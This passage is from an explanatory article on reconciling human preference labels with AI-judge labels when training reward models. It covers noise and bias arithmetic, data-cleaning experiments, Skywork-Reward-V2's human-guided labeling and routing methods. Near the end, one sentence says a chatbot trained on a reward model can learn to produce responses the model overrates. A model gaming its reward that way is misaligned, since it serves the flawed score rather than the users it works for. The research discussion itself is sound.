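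Individual students gave the same preference in both tasks only 60% of the time, about as often as two different students agreed when both made direct comparisons (59%). Most of the mismatches involved a tie in one task and a winner in the other. Students reversed their own choice in 12% of cases, while two students making direct comparisons chose opposite winners in 19%.

Only about a quarter of the pairs that caused strong disagreement in one task also did so in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the task than on the individual pair.

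The effect of the task may be smaller than it appears, because no student repeated the same task, and people are inconsistent even when nothing changes, as the repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed. Strong disagreement between just two students may also be partly chance, so some pairs would probably stop being disputed on a second attempt in either format. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined, which gave the students more room to change their minds.

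The study still gives developers a reason to be careful when a judge scores responses one at a time and the human label comes from a direct comparison. The two may disagree because they did different tasks. (Dsouza and Kovatchev tested language models as well, but none with more than 8 billion parameters, so those results say little about current judges.)

### Finding the cause of a dispute

Disputes with different causes can look the same in a dataset. For example, a user might type "mercury facts for a school talk" and vote for response B, while the judge prefers response A.

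- If A is about the planet and the talk is about the metal, the judge misread the request.
- If both responses are about the planet and B calls it the hottest in the solar system, the user has probably overlooked an error, because Venus is hotter.
- If both are accurate, and A has more facts while B is easier to read aloud, both verdicts are reasonable.

A developer can tell these cases apart by giving each side the information it lacked. If the judge switches to B when told that the talk is about the metal, its original label was a misreading and the vote should stand. If the user switches to A after learning about Venus, the vote was a mistake by the user's own standard. The user should see the evidence about Venus but not the judge's verdict or argument, which the user might rely on too much.

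Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues couldn't ask users such questions because they worked with votes already cast. The 1,102 votes that GPT-4.1 reversed could therefore reflect any mixture of misread requests, overlooked errors and differences in taste.

Some users will learn that B has an error about Venus and still prefer it because it's easier to read aloud. They haven't made a mistake, because they've decided that the error matters less to them than the style. A developer who wants an accurate chatbot can still choose A, but that is a decision about the chatbot's purpose.

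When both responses are accurate and neither side changes its verdict, one vote is a poor guide to what other users want. The developer can ask more people who have the same request and record what share of them prefers each response. If 60 out of 100 prefer B, the reward model should give B a 60% chance of being preferred, which means scoring it about 0.4 points higher than A.

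## Training experiments with corrected and mixed labels

Developers settle disputes over labels mainly so that they can train on the resulting labels. A reward model learns from many pairs at once, so some kinds of error cancel out and others accumulate. A dataset with fewer wrong labels can therefore produce a worse reward model if more of its errors accumulate.

### Random errors and shared tastes

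*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) sets out the assumption behind most reward models. Each response pair has a probability p that a member of the population prefers response A, and one annotator's label is a random draw from that population. With enough labels, a flexible reward model settles on a score difference that predicts p:

r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p)).

Now suppose annotators misclick on a share e of pairs, whichever response they prefer. These errors pull p towards one half, just as an adjudicator's random errors pull the judge's share of won disputes towards one half:

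p′ = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p), which rearranges to p′ − 1/2 = (1 − 2e)(p − 1/2).

As long as e is below 1/2, p′ stays on the same side of 1/2 as p, and the better response keeps the higher score.

Suppose response A is short and accurate, while response B is longer and has a wrong date. Careful readers prefer A 70% of the time. If annotators flip 20% of their labels, the share of labels favoring A becomes p′ = 0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.62. A still scores higher, but the score difference falls from 0.85 to 0.49, and the developer needs about three times as many labels to be equally sure of the order.

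A taste for length can reverse the order. If the label source adds one point to the score of the longer response, then

p′ = sigmoid(0.85 − 1) ≈ 0.46,

and B comes out ahead. The table shows how likely it is that most of the labels favor A.

| Errors in the labels | Labels favoring A | Most of 9 labels favor A | Most of 999 labels favor A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 90% | Almost certain |
| 20% flipped at random | 62% | 77% | Almost certain |
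| One-point bonus for length | 46% | 41% | Less than 1% |

When the labels share a bias towards longer responses, collecting more of them only makes the reward model more likely to get this pair wrong. A bias towards confident responses, like the one Hosking and colleagues found in crowdworkers, would have the same effect.

To learn the right order for each kind of pair, a reward model needs labels that are wrong less than half the time on that kind, and a low average error rate doesn't guarantee this. An annotator who is wrong on 10% of all pairs may be wrong on 60% of those where a fluent response hides a subtle mistake, and the reward model will learn the wrong order for those.

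More accurate labels can produce a worse reward model. For example, annotators might mislabel 25% of every kind of pair, while an AI judge mislabels only the 10% of pairs in which the worse response is more polished. With enough data, a reward model can learn the right order from the annotators' labels, but from the judge's labels it will learn to prefer polish to substance. Real annotators and judges make both kinds of error, so only a training experiment can show which labels work better.

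### Removing or flipping the labels GPT-4o disputed

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data. They trained Llama3-8B on the original and cleaned versions of four datasets using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference labels without a separate reward model. Crowdworkers labeled the pairs in Anthropic-HH and HelpSteer2. The labels in UltraFeedback came from GPT-4's scores, and those in PKU-SafeRLHF came from a combination of human and AI annotation.

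In one method, Yeh and Li had GPT-4o score both responses from 1 to 10 and treated a label as disputed if the rejected response scored higher. In another, they treated a label as disputed if a majority of six public reward models voted against it. They then either removed the disputed pairs or flipped their labels. The table shows the average score that a separate reward model gave the chatbots trained on the resulting data.

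| Dataset | No cleaning | GPT-4o, removed | GPT-4o, flipped | Votes, removed | Votes, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 6.11 | 5.77 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.19 | 3.99 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 6.93 | 5.75 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 5.66 | 5.30 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

On all four datasets, removing the pairs whose labels GPT-4o disputed produced a better chatbot than flipping those labels. Compared with no cleaning, removal helped on three datasets, while flipping made the chatbot worse on all four.

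Removal after a vote helped on all four datasets with the first base model, but the results were less consistent when Yeh and Li repeated the experiment with four more. Across all five models, the average score rose every time on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, but in only 5 of 10 cases on the other two datasets.

Removing disputed labels is safer than replacing them with the AI judge's choices. Suppose the judge disputes 300 of 1,000 labels and is right in 60% of those disputes, and 5% of the undisputed labels are wrong. Removing the disputed labels leaves 700 labels with a 5% error rate, while adopting the judge's choices keeps all 1,000 but raises the error rate to 15.5%.

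- If the developer keeps every label, 215 of 1,000 are wrong (21.5%).
- If the developer flips the disputed labels, 155 of 1,000 are wrong (15.5%).
- If the developer removes the disputed pairs, 35 of 700 are wrong (5%).

Flipping would increase the number of wrong labels if the judge were right in fewer than half of the disputes. That may have happened with GPT-4o, but Yeh and Li acknowledge that they had no correct labels to compare with, so they couldn't measure how many of the disputed labels were wrong.

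They also offer another explanation. When they examined 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the reward models had voted against, they found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. Flipping the label doesn't fix a poor prompt. Some of the 50 also had correct labels, which flipping would have made wrong. In Anthropic-HH, some pairs contained two harmful responses. GPT-4o had to choose one of them, so it left about half of these pairs in the dataset by chance, while voting by the six reward models was more likely to remove them.

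Removing disputed labels also carries a risk, as the earlier pair shows. Seventy percent of annotators prefer A, the short, accurate response. If an AI judge always prefers the longer response, it disagrees with all of their labels, and removing those labels leaves only the ones from the 30% who chose B. The reward model is then trained only on labels that favor the response with the wrong date. Removing disputed labels therefore protects a dataset from a judge's random errors but can reinforce its consistent preferences.

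Part of the improvement from cleaning may also have little to do with wrong labels. Another of the 13 methods kept the 6,000 prompts with the most topic tags, without using the labels. On Anthropic-HH, that is less than 4% of the data, yet the chatbot trained on it scored 6.72, below the 7.29 for removal by vote but well above the 6.11 for removing the examples GPT-4o disputed.

Yeh and Li also tried rDPO, a version of DPO designed to tolerate noisy labels. Removing pairs by vote still raised the average score on all four datasets. Label errors that weren't purely random could explain this, but so could the removal of poor prompts.

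GPT-4o and Llama 3 date from 2024, so these scores are out of date. A current judge would probably dispute fewer correct labels, so flipping the labels it disputes would do less harm than it did here.

### Benchmarks with labels from a similar judge

Yeh and Li also had GPT-4o compare responses from the chatbots trained on cleaned and original data, using the same prompt as when it disagreed with the labels. This favours any method that moves the chatbot towards GPT-4o's preferences.

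An invented case shows how large such an advantage can be. An AI judge and a group of annotators are each right on 80% of pairs and err independently. One reward model copies the judge's verdicts exactly, and another copies the annotators'. The two models are equally accurate, but on a benchmark labeled by the judge, the first scores 100% and the second 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). So when a benchmark's labels come from a similar judge, a better score doesn't prove that a corrected label is right.

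In this experiment, GPT-4o's own method did not win despite the advantage. With GPT-4o as the judge, chatbots trained after removal by vote won or tied 65% to 77% of comparisons with chatbots trained on the original data, compared with 47% to 73% for chatbots trained after removal of the examples GPT-4o itself disputed. The result is more convincing because the judge favored a rival's method over its own.

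These rates are inflated because they count ties as successes. Two equally good chatbots that tied 20% of the time would each have a rate of 60%. Each rate also comes from only 200 prompts, so its margin of error is about 7 points.

The average scores in the table may favor the voting method for a similar reason. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that many leading open reward models share base models or training data. These include the model that scored the chatbots and several of the six voters. Yeh and Li found much the same pattern with two other scoring models, but one of those is closely related to one of the voters. They also compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human ones on 50 Anthropic-HH examples. The high agreement they report is reassuring, but the sample is small and comes from one dataset.

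### What human checking added in Skywork-Reward-V2

Liu, Zeng and colleagues, at the developer Skywork AI, built a dataset from 40 million existing response pairs. They used a small amount of careful human work to guide AI labeling of the rest. They repeated the first stage eight times, in roughly these steps:

1. Language models describe each pair: the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, what a good response needs, and how to judge this particular pair.
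2. Annotators check a selection of pairs with the help of these descriptions. They have to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code. They may consult AI assistants, but must reach the final verdict themselves.
3. The team trains a reward model on AI labels and tests it on the pairs that people have checked.
4. For each pair the reward model gets wrong, the team looks for up to eight similar pairs that nobody has checked. If the reward model is right with probability p, the limit is 8(1 − p), rounded up, so a confident correct prediction brings in only one.
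5. Several language models label the new pairs, with similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples.

In the second stage, the team filtered the remaining millions of pairs without human review, using the best reward model from the first stage and another trained only on human-checked pairs. This left about 26 million pairs.

Humans labeled less than half a percent of the final dataset. Fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the researchers, produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 pairs in total.

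Liu and colleagues ran smaller experiments on the first round to find out what each part contributed. When AI judges alone filtered the added pairs, the reward model's average benchmark score rose by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human checking raised it by 2.3 points. Giving the AI judges similar human-checked examples raised it by 0.9 points.

Another experiment varied the help available to the annotators. The reward model started at 71.0, and its gain depended on how they worked:

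- 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two responses
- 1.1 points when they also saw the AI-written descriptions
- 3.2 points when they followed the full procedure, with search engines and AI assistants

The annotators worked on a different set of pairs each time. Reward models trained on these sets already differed by up to 0.6 points before any checking, so the 0.4-point gain could reflect the choice of pairs. The 3.2-point gain is too large for that.

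Liu and colleagues conclude that human work is crucial. Their results support this for annotators who look things up and use AI tools, but those who only read the two responses, as many annotators do, improved the reward model barely more than AI judges alone. To save time, the team also had language models check many of the objective pairs before an annotator saw them, so the largest gain came from people and AI working together.

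The team also measured how often different methods reproduced the human-checked labels.

| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI judges alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI judges with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| AI judges with human guidance and similar examples | 93% | 84% |

Unaided people did better than AI judges here, particularly on subjective pairs. But the reference labels also came from people who followed the team's procedure, so agreement with them may reflect shared habits as well as accuracy. On math and code, Liu and colleagues found language models more reliable than their annotators, who weren't always experts.

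### Why flipping worked for Skywork

Unlike Yeh and Li, Liu and colleagues found that flipping labels helped. They trained a version of their largest reward model on the 26 million pairs plus flipped pairs from the 14 million they had discarded. Its average score over seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6.

The likely reason is that their filter was better at finding wrong labels. When people reviewed a sample of the pairs whose labels it had flipped, they agreed with the change 92% of the time, compared with only 57% and 61% for two older Skywork reward models used as the filter. A newer version of the 61% model was one of the six voters in Yeh and Li's study. If 39% of the flipped labels are wrong, a developer would do better to remove the flipped pairs, but if only 8% are wrong, the extra data may be worth keeping.

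Benchmark scores support the flipped labels more strongly here because the benchmarks' labels come from different sources. RMB's labels started from GPT-4's ratings, so the 2.9-point gain there is weak evidence about who was right. But scores also rose by 3.4 points on JudgeBench and 3.8 on the correctness part of PPE, where the labels come from answer keys and tests, and by 2.5 points on PPE's set of votes from Chatbot Arena. If the filter merely imposed an AI judge's tastes, there would be no obvious reason for all of these scores to improve.

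The gain probably didn't come from the extra data alone, because in an earlier experiment 12 million additional pairs with their original labels produced almost no improvement. Still, Liu and colleagues say they haven't studied the flipped pairs thoroughly and that some of the new labels may be wrong.

The experiment is weaker evidence about correcting human labels. The team put all pairs with original human labels into the first stage, which had fewer than a million pairs, so most of the 14 million discarded pairs must have come from the second stage. So the flips mostly replaced labels that didn't come from people. The experiment shows that reward models guided by careful human checking can correct such labels, but not that an AI judge should overrule an annotator.

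The better reward models also produced better chatbots. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 40.9 on four tests when Liu and colleagues trained it with the new 8-billion-parameter reward model, compared with 34.4 when they used an older Skywork model more than three times as large. One of the four tests is MT-Bench, for which Zheng and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge, so this result may partly reflect an AI judge's preferences.

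### Combining GPT-4 with a crowd

Developers can combine human and AI labels instead of choosing between them. He, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this in *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* for a different task, classifying parts of sentences from scientific abstracts. In the study, 415 Mechanical Turk workers labeled 3,177 sentence fragments as background, purpose, method, finding or something else. Each fragment received 20 labels through each of two interfaces. A biomedical expert on the research team provided the labels that counted as correct.

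| Source of the labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Workers, simple majority vote | 44.2% or 47.7%, depending on the interface |
| Workers, best method | 81.5% |
| GPT-4 | 83.6% |
| GPT-4 and workers, best method | 87.5% |

The best method excluded unreliable workers and then applied a simplified version of Dawid and Skene's method that uses a single accuracy for each source. The choice of method mattered a great deal. A simple majority vote that included GPT-4 with the crowd was at most 61% accurate, because GPT-4 had only one vote among many.

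The combination worked because GPT-4 and the workers were good at different things. GPT-4 recognized 78% of the findings, compared with 85% for the workers' combined labels, but it did better on the other classes. He and colleagues suggest that combining sources helps when one is strong where the other is weak.

A developer may struggle to repeat this success. He and colleagues compared 16 combinations of interface and method after excluding unreliable workers. Only 2 beat GPT-4 alone, and the researchers needed the expert's labels to identify them. The expert's labels are also an imperfect standard. A computer scientist on the team who knew the task well agreed with the expert on 85.9% of the fragments, slightly less than the best combination did.

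The 2023 version of GPT-4 is also now outdated, and a stronger model would leave the crowd fewer mistakes to correct. He and colleagues also didn't collect preferences or train a model on the combined labels. Their result is a reason to try combining an AI judge that catches factual errors with users who know what they meant to ask, but it doesn't show that this would produce a better reward model.

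### Choosing which pairs people should label

A cheaper approach is to get one label per pair and decide in advance whether a human or an AI should supply it. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025), Bai and colleagues did this in 2022 by training their reward model on AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness.

Later methods decide for each pair whether people or an AI should label it. The rule that Jain and colleagues tested on factual sentences sends an item to people when the AI judge's confidence is low, to get as many labels right as possible. Hybrid preference routing (HyPER), by Miranda and colleagues, is instead designed to produce the best reward model. According to *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), it predicts how well reward models would perform if trained on different mixtures of human and AI labels, then uses these predictions to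 decide which pairs go to people.

If a reward model already scores the better response far above the other, another correct label barely changes the model, so paying a person to check that pair wastes money. Human labels are more useful for pairs where the AI judge repeatedly makes the same mistake, because the reward model would otherwise learn to rank those responses in the wrong order.

HyPER's choices are limited by the quality of the performance test they are based on. If a model similar to the AI judge labeled that test, HyPER would tend to send too many pairs to the judge, including those the judge consistently gets wrong.

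Miranda and colleagues tested HyPER on reward models and on best-of-N selection, in which a chatbot writes several responses and the reward model picks one. They left open whether the gains carry over to training the chatbot. Training is a harder test because the chatbot can learn to produce the kinds of responses the reward model overrates, including some it would rarely have written before.

*Who Should We Listen to More?* also divides labels between people and AI, but examines whose preferences the result represents. It uses a limited budget of human labels on selected pairs, labels the others with AI, and trains a chatbot on both with DPO. It then evaluates the mixture by how well it serves different personas, which stand for users with different preferences. A mixture that works well on average can still serve some users badly if the AI judge tends to mispredict what they want, and labels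 from those users would be the most useful to collect.
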